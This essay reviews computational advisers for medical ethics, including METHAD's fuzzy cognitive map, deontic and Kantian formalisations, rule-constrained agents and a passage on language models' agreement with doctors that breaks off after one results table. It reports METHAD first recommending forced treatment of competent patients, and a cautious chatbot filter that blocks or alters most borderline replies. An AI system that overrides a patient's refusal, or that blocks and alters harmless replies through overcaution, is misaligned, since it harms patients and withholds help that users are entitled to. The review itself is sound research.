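Hospitals face many dilemmas besides refusals, and Meier and colleagues wanted an adviser that could handle a range of them. They decided against inductive logic programming because its answers are either true or false, whereas ethics committees often need graded ones. They also expected the rules to become long and convoluted, because so many factors interact in real cases. They also rejected deep neural networks, which need enormous numbers of examples and whose inner workings people usually cannot interpret.

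They chose a fuzzy cognitive map, which is a small network in which every node stands for something a person can name. METHAD has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes hold facts about the case, such as whether the patient has decision-making capacity, and others stand for the principles. Each connection has a weight, which is positive if one node raises another and negative if it lowers it. At each step, a node takes the values *x* of the nodes that feed into it, multiplies them by the weights *w* of the connections, adds them up and passes the total through an S-shaped function *f* that keeps the result between 0 and 1:

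new value = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ)

The calculation starts from the surgeon's twenty inputs. The woman's capacity raises the autonomy node, which affects how strongly the map follows her preference, while the years of life she would gain raise the beneficence node. The calculation repeats until the values settle, and the output node then gives the recommendation as a number between 0 and 1. A user can plot the values at each step to see how the answer developed. In one published example, a patient with limited capacity asks for a treatment that would probably not lengthen her life and would make it worse. The recommendation follows her wishes at first but ends up against the treatment.

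The weights come from a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates evolution. It starts with random sets of weights and runs the training cases through each. The sets whose outputs come closest to the ethicists' answers survive and are combined to form a new generation, with occasional random mutations. The process stops when the results are good enough or no longer improve.

Meier and colleagues trained the map on two thirds of their 69 cases and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with three different splits, training ten maps for each. They counted an output of 0.5 or more as support for the treatment.

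| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement on test cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Request for or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
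| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All | 69 | 92% | 75% |

The drop from 92% to 75% is unsurprising for a map with 54 connections that learned from about 46 cases at a time. The figures for individual categories are very rough, and three mental health cases are too few to show anything.

Even the 75% is hard to interpret. A program that always recommended treatment would also agree with the ethicists some of the time, and the article does not report how often they favoured treatment. The team also added near-copies of its cases, each with one input changed, so that the map could learn which inputs mattered. The article does not explain whether the team always kept a case and its near-copies together when it separated training cases from test cases. If it did not, some test cases were near-copies of training cases, and agreement on new cases is probably lower than 75%.

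### Where METHAD went wrong

METHAD at first did worst on what should have been the easiest question, whether to treat a fully competent patient who refuses highly beneficial treatment. Its score for treating the patient anyway was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' score. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a recommendation to treat the patient by force, so METHAD could have recommended force even where the ethicists' score was 0. MedEthEx could not have made this mistake, because forcing treatment was never one of its options.

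Meier (2026) explains in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* that autonomy and medical benefit both favoured treatment in the vast majority of training cases, because most patients want treatment that is likely to help them a great deal. The few patients who refused it, usually for religious reasons, were not enough to teach the map that a competent refusal overrides the benefit. The training data would have made it hard to tell whether doctors treat patients because treatment helps or because patients agree to it.

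The team responded by adding variations of cases in which autonomy is the deciding factor. In an example published with the results, a competent patient refuses life-saving treatment. METHAD's support for treatment rises sharply at first because of the enormous benefit, then falls as the refusal takes effect, and the map finally recommends not treating the patient.

It is unclear how complete the repair was. METHAD's advice matched the ethicists' judgement on 92% of refusals in the test sets, so it was wrong on about one in twelve, but the article does not report whether this figure dates from before or after the extra cases were added. Nor does it report whether the errors were in favour of respecting refusals or overriding them. Wrongly respecting a refusal could lead to the death of a patient who lacks capacity, while wrongly overriding one could lead a doctor to restrain and treat a competent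 patient, which is the error a constraint should prevent.

### Can more data secure a constraint?

The proof about the MedEthEx verdicts covers weighted sums, so it does not apply directly to METHAD's map, which uses S-shaped functions. An S-shaped function is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, so a node can behave almost like a switch. The other nodes' values cannot exceed 1, which limits how far they can raise the output. A strong enough connection from competent refusal to the output could therefore keep the output below 0.5 however great the benefit. Weights that respect the constraint probably exist.

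The genetic algorithm favours weights that come close to the ethicists' answers overall, so it can keep a map that fails badly on one rare kind of patient if the map does well on everyone else. Adding more refusals to the training cases makes that failure count for more, and with enough of them, the map will probably get most refusals right. But it may still fail on a combination of inputs that nobody included, such as a very young adult with an unusually high chance of a full recovery.

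Testing on more cases does not solve the problem either. If an adviser handled 3,000 refusals by competent patients without error, that would show only that its error rate was probably below one in a thousand, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. METHAD's entire dataset contained 11 refusals of any kind.

A developer could do better by examining the map itself. If a larger medical benefit can only raise the output and a larger risk can only lower it, the hardest case is a competent refusal of a treatment with the greatest benefit and no risk. A map that stays below 0.5 there will stay below 0.5 for every milder case, by the same logic that let MedEthEx learn from a single antibiotic case. Some inputs are less simple, such as whether the patient prefers a longer life or a better one, so the developer might need to search many combinations. The map has only 21 nodes, so a computer could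 probably do this. Meier and colleagues point out that people can inspect the map's weights and compare them with ethicists' views, but they report no such check.

More data can make violations rarer, but only the program's structure or a check of every case it could face can guarantee that none occur. Once a developer knows which constraint to check for, it may be simpler to write that constraint into the program and train the map only on the remaining decisions.

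### Where the training answers come from

A program that learns from past cases needs examples marked with the right answers, which programmers call labels. Pathologists can label images that show cancer, but ethics has no equivalent of a biopsy, so its labels depend on someone's moral judgement. For MedEthEx, Anderson and colleagues used the views of Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote a standard book on deciding for others, and of their project's ethicist, whose opinions they say reflect a general consensus.

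Meier and colleagues considered three sources for an adviser to learn from. They rejected court judgments because courts consider ethically irrelevant factors and because what is legal is not always ethical. They rejected public surveys because a survey cannot convey all the details of a clinical case. They chose the decisions of ethics committees and aimed to replicate the advice that committees typically give, though they admit that these decisions are not objectively correct either.

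The labels are further from real committees' decisions than this suggests. The team took its cases from published collections, to avoid the habits of any one hospital or country, and used the book's solution where there was one. Otherwise, the institute's own ethicists decided what a committee would most likely have said. In a technical companion paper, *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics*, Hein, Meier and colleagues (2022) therefore claim only that the map approximates the answers of the team's own ethicists fairly well. It is an open question whether the map would also match the answers of a committee in Boston or Rome.

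Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, argue that a system trained on committees' past decisions can at best equal those committees. Software can become better than radiologists at finding lung cancer because its training includes scans on which radiologists missed a tumour that was later found. Later evidence does not reveal a committee's mistake about a ventilator in the same way. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues accept that matching a committee would still be useful when there is no time to convene one, and that a system trained on the decisions of many committees might avoid the mistakes of any single one.

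This argument applies less to refusals by competent patients, where the task is to follow a consensus reliably rather than improve on it. A tired surgeon would gain a lot even from an adviser that was only as good as an average committee. METHAD initially fell short of that standard on these cases.

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also object to the choice of cases. They call the examples that METHAD learned from rather obvious, and doubt that the trade-offs in them carry over to hard cases. It is fairly clear that an unconscious adult should have a difficult operation that will very probably save her life. It is much less clear whether a child should spend three months in painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life, which is how they describe the case of the British baby Charlie Gard.

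The project's own design supports this criticism. On its web page at the Technical University of Munich, Meier and colleagues describe using situations where there is common agreement about what is permissible. Every case also needs a label for or against treatment, which favours cases with a clear answer. In their survey, Fox and colleagues found that American ethics services recommend a single best course in fewer than half of their cases. A system that learns only from cases with one answer will still produce a number for cases on which reasonable people disagree, even though it has no examples of how to handle them.

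Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest two ways of getting beyond committees. One is to collect very large numbers of ordinary people's judgements about simple cases, so that a program could learn how people respond to harm, consent and fairness. The other is to start with such judgements, then revise them and ethical principles in light of each other. Either could provide far more data than 69 textbook cases. But the first would be a risky source for a constraint, because the woman's right to refuse blood is supposed to protect her however many people think she is making a terrible mistake.

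Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, point out that many of METHAD's numerical inputs are subjective, so different users would get different advice about the same patient. Quality of life is the clearest example. Meier and colleagues themselves note that people without a disability often underestimate how good life with one can be. They let users choose a questionnaire suited to the patient's illness and recommend involving the patient, which should help. A simple test would be to give several clinicians the same patient's notes and compare the results, but their article does not report one.

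An input can also be missing altogether. Meier and colleagues give the example of a map with no input for whether treatment would make life worse, which learns to recommend any treatment that the patient accepts and that prolongs life enough, however painful. The transfusion case suggests another omission, because none of the inputs they describe records whether somebody is pressuring the patient. MedEthEx's definition of an autonomous refusal took such pressure into account, and checking for it would be the surgeon's main reason for speaking to the woman alone.

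### Justice and the choice of theory

METHAD uses three of the four principles. Meier and colleagues left out justice because people disagree about what a fair distribution of medical resources would be. Libertarians stress individual choice, egalitarians equal access, communitarians the welfare of the community, and utilitarians the greatest total benefit. Health systems differ accordingly. The British one gives a lot of weight to how much each treatment improves health relative to its cost, while the American one has traditionally left people to arrange their own care. During the pandemic, countries published quite different rules for allocating intensive care beds. Any setting for a justice node would have built one of these views into the advice, so METHAD's advice covers only the individual patient, and the user decides whether a treatment costs too much.

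In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) call this a missed opportunity and say that any algorithm that ignores justice is unethical. They argue that social and economic conditions are connected to every other factor in a decision, and that a system like METHAD would operate in hospitals that people already have unequal access to. They also want the data to include the values of patients, families and communities.

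Leaving out the distribution of resources seems reasonable for a question like the surgeon's, because the price of blood has no bearing on whether he may force it on the woman. It would be a serious gap if two patients needed the last intensive care bed, and the adviser should then escalate the case. Rahimzadeh and colleagues are right, though, that the issue remains even without the node. If a poor patient has a worse outlook because she could not afford earlier treatment, her smaller expected benefit enters the map as a medical fact and weakens the case for treating her.

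MedEthEx also left out justice, because justice was not at issue in its dilemma. Anderson and colleagues hoped to add it later, and thought bioethicists might agree about it more than people in other fields. The variety of pandemic rules suggests they were too optimistic about this agreement.

Coin and Dubljević argue that METHAD's data are not the only reason it leans towards treatment. They say its map counts outcomes twice, as benefits and as harms, and leaves too little room for duties that do not concern outcomes. They also object that the output has no neutral value, because every number counts as for or against the treatment.

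The complaint about double counting is only partly convincing, because the benefits and harms of a treatment are different effects and a doctor needs to know both. Including outcomes in the map through two principles can increase their overall influence, but it can also let harms count against benefits. Giving too much weight to outcomes would explain the system's early failure on refusals, but Meier's explanation, that the training data contained too few refusals, accounts for it equally well.

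Meier and colleagues say that a number near 0.5 can alert users to a borderline case, but their scoring treats 0.49 and 0.51 as opposite answers. This defect is easy to fix, because an adviser could withhold a recommendation between, say, 0.4 and 0.6 and escalate the case. That would not have been enough for competent refusals, because the adviser would still give confident wrong answers.

Coin and Dubljević favour a different model, which scores the agent, the deed and the consequences separately, each from −2 to +2, with 0 for missing information. At first, they would let machines decide only when all three scores point the same way. Forcing blood on the bleeding woman would be a bad deed with a good consequence, so they would leave that decision to people. This is safer than recommending force, but it would leave the surgeon without an answer to a question that most ethicists find easy.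 The model began as an account of how people make moral judgements. Coin and Dubljević want to apply it to machines that act by themselves, such as a rescue robot deciding whether to amputate the leg of someone trapped in a collapsed building. The caution makes more sense for such machines than for an adviser.

Other critics question the whole undertaking. Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou, writing in the same journal issue as Rahimzadeh and colleagues, complain that METHAD's designers never explained why software was the right way to help with ethical decisions, and wonder what benefit it could bring. The project's website lists 26 individuals or groups who have commented on METHAD. Meier and colleagues answered some of them in *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* (2022). According to its PhilArchive summary, the reply separates criticism of how they developed METHAD from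 the broader question of whether anyone should use such systems.

### Work since 2022

Published work on METHAD since then has mostly restated the original results. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* (Meier and Hein, 2023) described the same design and reasons for using committee decisions, without new tests. In 2026 Meier compared METHAD with chatbots and still gave its accuracy as 75%, which he considers good for a pilot but much too low for clinical use. Meier and colleagues had estimated in 2022 that the system would need hundreds of new cases to become more reliable, and the 2026 article does not mention adding any.

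In *MedEthEx*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) presented their adviser as a first step towards machines that could interact with patients in an ethically sensitive way. The Andersons later extended the method to medication reminders in two systems, EthEl and GenEth.

Meier now thinks the ideal adviser would combine METHAD's definite numerical judgement with a justification in words, which METHAD cannot give. Until such a system exists and is considerably more accurate, he recommends using these tools for teaching and leaving real decisions to people.

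## How can duties be built in as fixed rules?

A rule written into a program applies even to patients unlike any in a training set, as long as the program receives the right facts about them. Since 2006, researchers have tried proving that an action satisfies a chosen ethical code, computerising Kant's tests, and adding written rules on top of a learned system.

### Obligatory, permitted and forbidden

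Ordinary logic deals with what is true. Deontic logic adds operators for what ought to be: O*p* means that *p* is obligatory, P*p* that it is permitted and F*p* that it is forbidden. An act is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, and permitted if not doing it is not obligatory. Two sentences about the bleeding woman look like this, with ¬ for "not":

- The surgeon must not transfuse her: F*t*, which is the same as O¬*t*.
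- The surgeon may ask her again: P*a*, which is the same as ¬O¬*a*.

In standard deontic logic, obligations never contradict each other. If the surgeon ought to tell the woman something, it cannot also be true that he ought not to tell her.

That assumption causes trouble once somebody has breached a duty. Suppose a colleague transfuses the woman while she is under anaesthetic, and the surgeon walks in while the blood is still running. A bare rule against transfusing her doesn't help him. He presumably ought to stop the infusion, tell her when she wakes and report what happened, but he has these duties only because his colleague broke another one. Logicians call them contrary-to-duty obligations.

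The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic mishandles such duties. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, give a surgical version:

1. Jones ought to perform life-saving surgery: O*s*.
2. It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient he is going to: O(*s* → *t*).
3. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient he is going to: ¬*s* → O¬*t*.
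4. Jones does not perform it: ¬*s*.

All four could easily be true of a real hospital. But the first two imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, and the last two imply that he ought not to. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that permits whatever it can prove permissible might permit any act. Bringsjord and colleagues had not solved this problem but were working on it.

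A common repair is to make every obligation conditional on a situation. In dyadic deontic logic, O{*A*|*B*} means that *A* is obligatory given *B*. Jones should tell the patient about the surgery if it is going ahead, and if it is not, he should not say that it is. A clinical adviser needs the same structure, including a rule for what to do after each constraint is breached.

### Robots that need a proof

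Bringsjord and colleagues proposed that hospital robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible under a code that people have chosen. The researchers trusted proofs more than tests, and wanted proofs that human overseers could follow.

In the example, two robots work overnight in intensive care. One looks after a patient on life support whose organs could save five other people, and the other looks after a patient in severe pain who needs an expensive drug. The first robot could end life support, and the second could delay the drug to save money. The program works with four ethical codes. A harsh utilitarian code requires the first robot to end life support, and an extended version also requires the second to delay the drug. A humane code forbids delaying the drug, and its extended version also forbids ending life support.

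For each code, the program tries to prove that both patients will get proper care. It succeeds only for the extended humane code. The basic humane code fails because it has no rule about life support, the kind of gap a committee could miss when reading a list of rules.

However, the proof depends on the designers' choices. They labelled proper care for both patients as the best outcome and assumed that the robots meet their obligations. A hospital that labelled the five transplants as the best outcome could get an equally valid proof in favour of killing the patient. Bringsjord and colleagues accept this, since they offer a tool for applying a code and express no preference between ethical theories.

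When the robots cannot reach a verdict, they stop and consult people. This is an early form of escalation, but stopping can itself cause harm in intensive care, where a patient may be waiting for pain relief. If an adviser had to prove every act permissible before allowing it, it could also block both treating the bleeding woman and leaving her alone. An adviser should instead remove only the options it can show are forbidden, and escalate when it cannot tell.

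### Computerising Kant

Hooker and Kim try to derive the rules rather than take a code as given. They treat an action as a plan of the form "if reasons *C* apply, do *A*". The plan passes their generalisation test only if the person acting, *a*, can rationally believe that the following is possible:

*C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) ∧ ∀*x*(*C*(*x*) ⇒ *A*(*x*))

In words, the reasons apply to *a*, *a* does the act, and everyone else to whom the reasons apply does it too. For example, an ambulance driver might use his siren to reach a meeting with his boss. If everybody did this whenever they were late for anything important, the city would crack down and he could no longer get away with it. He might try to escape the test by describing his plan narrowly, as using the siren only when he is late for his boss in heavy traffic. Hooker and Kim therefore require the plan to be as general as his real reasoning.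 If he would also use the siren to collect his children on time, the meeting with his boss is not his real reason.

Their autonomy test forbids a plan that the agent must believe would obstruct somebody else's plan in circumstances where both apply. If a woman plans to cross the road when no cars are coming, dragging her back from an empty road violates her autonomy. Pulling her out of the path of a car she has not seen does not, because she never planned to cross in front of one. Likewise, a transfusion obstructs a patient's plan if she intends to refuse blood even if she will die, but it may not if she intends to refuse it only while other treatments might work. The surgeon therefore has to ask her which she means.

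Informed consent works in a similar way. Hooker and Kim consider a patient who loses privileges when staff learn that he has missed his medicine. Reporting him respects his autonomy if he agreed to that policy when he entered the institution, understood it and had realistic alternatives. Without his agreement, reporting him can violate his autonomy.

Hooker and Kim do not count interfering with behaviour as a violation if the behaviour has no coherent rationale. This exception is risky in a hospital, because a surgeon who finds the woman's faith incoherent could conclude that the test does not protect her.

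*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) encodes Kant's universal law in Isabelle, software for constructing and checking formal proofs. The program takes a maxim, consisting of circumstances, an act and a goal, and tests whether the act would still achieve the goal if everyone adopted the maxim. It reproduces Kant's argument against lying but classes joking as permissible, because a joke can amuse people who do not believe it.

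Singh's version passed all eight of the tests Singh set for it, while an earlier formalisation passed two and the underlying logic alone passed none. Because Singh checked the program against these tests while building it, the perfect score is weaker evidence than an independent trial. Singh also found an inconsistency that a reader could easily miss, which arises if the universal law also covers empty maxims such as "When eating breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast".

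*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) uses a similar test in a logic that represents causes and purposes in more detail. The test distinguishes a murderer with a knife from a surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save her life. The surgeon's maxim passes because operations would still save lives if every surgeon performed them.

But a forced transfusion would apparently pass for the same reason. If every surgeon sedated and transfused patients who refused blood, the blood would still save them, unless many people began to avoid hospitals. Olson mentions that a rational agent must be free as well as alive, but formalises only the second requirement. Formalising freedom too might rule out the forced transfusion. As it stands, the universal law detects deception well but is poor at detecting force, so a Kantian adviser would also need something like Hooker and Kim's autonomy test.

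All these systems rely on a person to word the plan properly. Singh describes a man who lies for money only "when my name is John Doe", which passes because so few people could copy him. Olson notes that a murder might pass if the killer called it destroying a collection of cells. Since most clinicians already accept a few constraints, such as respecting a competent refusal, writing those down is safer for a hospital than deriving them again for each patient.

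### Rules placed over a learned system

Newer work lets a learned system make most decisions and limits it with written rules. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) places deontic constraints on an agent that learns to maximise its reward, but does not yet deal with conflicts between norms. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that ranks moral reasons and revises the ranking after feedback from simulated judges. The agent was trained in a simulation of a bridge, which is very different from a hospital ward.

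Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, divide an AI agent's decisions among three modules. One uses written rules to determine which kinds of action are permissible, a learned module chooses among them, and a guard blocks any choice that is not permissible. Their example is an imaginary AI therapist whose rules require it to protect private information. A patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself. Because his location is private, the therapist does nothing. A human overseer then adds a rule that it must report a foreseeable risk of harm, and gives that rule priority over privacy.

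This is a good way to correct rules, because the overseer can see which one failed. So far Jahn and colleagues have shown the complete design only in worked examples, though they cite two proof-of-concept implementations and plan a fuller evaluation.

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, offer more evidence, from a filter for the replies of mental-health chatbots. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled its four rules:

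- If the user is in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm, the reply must include a recognised crisis line.
- If the user's condition is moderate or worse, the reply must refer them to a licensed professional.
- The reply must never give a dose or instructions for taking a drug it names.
- If the conversation concerns self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not affirm the behaviour or set a numerical target.

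A language model answers fifteen factual questions about each exchange, and a text search checks a sixteenth, whether the reply contains the US emergency numbers 988 or 911. The rules then determine the verdict from these answers, so the same answers always produce the same verdict.

Lyu and colleagues also gave the rules to the same language model in prose and had it judge replies directly. Of 65 replies that already contained one of the numbers, it judged that 55 needed a crisis line. Yet in a separate check, it identified a crisis resource in 54 of those 55. The coded rule cannot make this mistake. But the filter raised more false alarms, requiring a crisis line in 48% of the conversations where the clinicians saw no violation, compared with 28% for the model judging directly. Coded rules are applied consistently, but the verdicts can still be wrong if the facts fed into them are wrong.

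### A design in six steps

Parts of these proposals fit together into an adviser that a hospital could inspect.

1. Record the facts and their sources. Each entry shows who supplied it, when, and whether it is an observation, a quotation from the patient or a judgement. "Unknown" is an allowed answer.
2. List the options. The clinician and the software can both add to the list, which always includes accepting the patient's decision.
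3. Delete every option that breaches a constraint, but keep it on the screen with the constraint beside it.
4. Rank the remaining options by their expected benefits and harms. A weighted sum or a trained map such as METHAD could do this, because neither can bring back a deleted option.
5. State the reason for the advice, including any fact that would reverse it.
6. Escalate if no option survives, if an unknown fact would change the answer, or if the leading options are too close to separate. The adviser names the person to call and says how soon they must answer.

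The fifth step needs particular care because formal checking can make bad inputs look authoritative. *CPUNeSy* (2026), which tests a system that checks a language model's reasoning, warns that the model can misread a clinical note even when the inference that follows passes the check. It recommends showing users the source evidence, telling them when the system has abstained, and separating checked answers from fallback ones.

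The hospital's ethics committee should approve the list of constraints, with patients, nurses, doctors and a lawyer taking part. The developer can translate the constraints into code but should not decide what they are, and nobody at the bedside should be able to switch one off. The rules that Lyu and colleagues tested relied on a much narrower group, two clinicians who both belonged to the research team. The more experienced one decided the label for 52 of the 94 items in the reference set. Lyu and colleagues warn against reading the rules as broadly agreed clinical judgement.

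Each version of the list needs a number, a date, the names of those who approved it and the reason for the change. Every piece of advice should include the version number so that a reviewer can reproduce the advice later. Before a new version goes live, the hospital should rerun a set of past cases and check the rules for contradictions with a solver, a program that searches for combinations of facts that break a stated requirement. Lyu and colleagues used a solver to prove seven properties of their rules and separately checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts.

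The record must also include the questions used to gather the facts. After one revision, the filter's blocking rate on 500 borderline prompts rose from 6% to 16%. Most of the increase came from rewording the questions put to the language model. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one of the 500 outcomes. A hospital that recorded changes to its rules but not to its questions could not have found the cause.

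### The transfusion case with five options

Suppose the surgeon has recorded that the woman is an informed adult with decision-making capacity, that she refuses blood even if she will die without it, and that she has not agreed to her family being told about her condition. The committee has approved constraints against treating patients over a competent refusal, deceiving them, or disclosing their information without consent.

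| Option | Constraint breached | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sedate her and transfuse | Competent refusal | Deleted |
| Tell her the blood is an iron infusion | Competent refusal, deception | Deleted |
| Tell her brother, who might persuade her | Confidentiality | Deleted |
| Explain again in private and offer alternatives | None | Ranked first |
| Accept the refusal and treat her without blood | None | Ranked second |

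Explaining again ranks first because it takes a few minutes and might uncover a misunderstanding or pressure from someone else. The surgeon should start closing the ulcer as soon as the patient agrees to that, even if they are still discussing blood. If she still refuses blood, he should move to the second option rather than keep asking, because repeated requests would put pressure on a frightened patient.

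The wording of the constraints matters. A rule against physical force would rule out the sedation but might allow the false iron infusion, which involves no struggle. A rule against giving a refused treatment by any method covers both. The adviser should also report which fact would change the result. The third option, telling her brother, is forbidden because she has not consented, so the surgeon can ask whether she would like him there.

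### When no option survives

A man has just tested positive for HIV and has not begun treatment. He plans to keep having unprotected sex with his wife, refuses to tell her, and forbids his doctor from telling her. Suppose the committee has also approved a constraint against leaving an identifiable person exposed to serious harm that a warning could prevent.

Telling the wife breaches confidentiality. Saying nothing leaves her exposed, and so does spending the next few weeks trying to persuade her husband. The doctor could ask the public health service to warn her without giving a name, but he is her only partner, so she would know who it was. Inviting her for a "routine" test would be deceptive, so the adviser deletes that option along with all the others.

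A committee could easily have approved both constraints without noticing that they can conflict, because they do so only when a patient's secret endangers someone else. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) reports a similar pattern in guidelines for patients with several illnesses, where conflicts often come from overlapping conditional exclusions rather than direct contradictions. A solver can search for such overlaps before one affects a patient.

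The adviser should not relax the constraints until an option passes, or switch to a weighted total without saying so, because the constraints would then be ordinary weights in the cases where they matter most. The design by Jahn and colleagues handles a conflict differently. When the suicidal patient in their example adds that nobody should intervene, the rules do not rank reporting the danger against respecting his wish, so both remain permitted and the learned module decides. An automated therapist may have to answer within seconds, but a doctor using an adviser can call a colleague.

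The adviser would therefore show the doctor which constraint each option breaches and pass the case to the person on call, who should answer before the man goes home. Meanwhile, the doctor can offer him treatment and keep talking to him.

Afterwards, the committee may decide that confidentiality needs an exception, as many professional codes already do. It could permit disclosure when an identifiable person faces serious harm, the patient has refused to warn them, and no less intrusive step would work. This still differs from weighing each case, because the committee fixes the conditions in advance and a doctor cannot meet them by pointing to a large enough benefit.

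The committee can test the new exception by rerunning past cases. If the exception allowed disclosure to prevent serious harm to anyone, the surgeon could tell the bleeding woman's brother about her condition, because she herself is in danger. Rerunning her case would reveal this mistake, and the committee could limit the exception to harm to other people.

### Uncertain facts

A delirious man keeps pulling out the drip treating his infection. His doctors are 97% sure he lacks capacity. If they are wrong, restraining him breaches the constraint against overriding a competent refusal.

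Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argue in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that absolute constraints handle uncertainty poorly. Suppose a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only shooting him will prevent it. Shooting him is permissible if he means to kill them and forbidden if he is innocent, but nobody can be certain which he is. If any chance of innocence forbids the shot, the constraint forbids almost everything. If a small enough chance is tolerable and there are two such skiers, shooting either one may be permissible, but shooting both carries too high a chance of killing an innocent person.

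The same thing happens in a hospital. Suppose the adviser tolerates a 3% chance of breaching the constraint, and doctors restrain 100 patients at that level of risk. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Each decision satisfies the rule, but the hospital is about 95% likely to override at least one competent refusal, and should expect to override about three. To keep the chance of any breach below 5%, it could accept a risk of at most about 0.05% (one in 2,000) for each patient. No bedside assessment of capacity is likely to be that reliable. The limit would also depend on how many patients the hospital treats, which is an odd basis for a patient's rights.

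When a hospital installs an adviser, one committee chooses the 3% for everybody, which weakens deontologists' usual reply that each doctor answers only for his own patient. The errors are also unlikely to be independent. If staff tend to mistake poor English for confusion, most of the breaches will affect patients who speak little English.

Zero tolerance would not work either, because some delirious patients would die of treatable infections. The committee has to choose a tolerance, publish the number of breaches it expects and check past cases for the errors it predicted. The adviser can reduce breaches by requesting a second assessment, or by favouring treatment that doctors can stop if the patient's mind clears.

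Lyu and colleagues measured how often a cautious filter changes or blocks replies. Their filter gives every unknown fact its more cautious value, so it treats a possible crisis as a real one. On the 500 borderline prompts, it left only 56 replies unchanged. It blocked 80 and added a referral to the other 364, almost always because it could not establish how distressed or impaired the user was. Treating unknown facts as harmless would have reduced the blocked replies to 24. Sending every conversation with an unknown fact to a person would have diverted 431. The two clinicians saw the drawbacks and kept the cautious setting, but Lyu and colleagues do not consider the filter ready for users.

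For a chatbot, the cautious choice is easy to identify, since giving someone a crisis line number they don't need does little harm. An adviser has no such safe default when a patient's capacity is unclear, because a mistake in either direction is grave, so it has to escalate. But the figure of 431 suggests that escalating over every unknown fact would soon overwhelm the people on call, so the adviser should escalate only when the missing fact would change its advice.

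### How much depends on the capacity judgement

Changing one recorded fact at a time shows which of them decide the transfusion case.

| What the surgeon records | Transfusing her | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original facts | Forbidden | Explain again, then accept |
| She would gain 5 years, not 40 | Forbidden | Explain again, then accept |
| Her risk of dying without blood is 10%, not near certainty | Forbidden | Explain again, then accept |
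| She lacks capacity but carries a valid card refusing blood | Forbidden | Follow the card |
| She lacks capacity, and nothing shows what she would have wanted | Permitted | Transfuse |
| Her capacity is in doubt | Undecided | Escalate |

The constraint is meant to hold almost regardless of the medical facts. But if the surgeon records that the patient lacks capacity and dismisses her talk of faith as confusion, the adviser will switch from forbidding the transfusion to recommending it, even if its reasoning after that entry is logically perfect. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* similarly argues that a robot with a perfect ethical reasoner could still behave unethically if its perceptions gave the reasoner the wrong inputs.

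The weighing of outcomes can also affect the entry. A surgeon who cannot bear to let a woman of 45 die may look harder for signs of confusion in her than in a woman of 90. The constraint prevents him from citing the forty years she would gain as a reason to override her decision, but those years could still influence his judgement of whether she is thinking clearly.

The form can make this harder. It should ask separately about each of the four abilities that make up capacity, with the patient's own words as evidence for each answer. The surgeon should complete it before he sees what the adviser would recommend if she has capacity and if she lacks it. If he finds that she lacks capacity and she is still objecting, a second clinician should assess her before the adviser lifts the constraint, unless she would die before the second assessment could be done.

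## Do language models respect duties when they advise?

The advisers described so far encode their duties in weights or rules that a person can read. A general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT has no comparable weights or rules that a hospital could inspect, so the practical way to find out whether its advice respects a duty is to give it cases and look at the answers.

A model that respected a constraint against transfusing the bleeding woman would always advise the surgeon against it, whether she stood to gain five years or fifty, however he worded the question, and whoever he said had the final say. None of the researchers discussed below ran exactly that test. They measured how often models agree with doctors, with each other and with their own earlier answers, and how much written instructions change the results. The evidence about constraints is therefore indirect, but most of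 it is discouraging.

### Agreement with doctors on autonomy

Mugu and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic wrote 44 hypothetical cases about patient autonomy, each ending in a yes-or-no question. Seven were about refusing treatment, and the rest covered topics such as capacity, consent and confidentiality. Five physicians from emergency medicine, surgery and radiology answered the questions, and their majority answer was the standard for judging the models. The researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, which are all old models now.

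The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

| Model | Matches before prompt changes | κ | Matches after | κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o | 27 of 44 | 0.32 | 39 of 44 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26 of 44 | 0.14 | 40 of 44 | 0.82 |
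| Gemini 1.5 | 22 of 44 | 0 | 38 of 44 | 0.73 |

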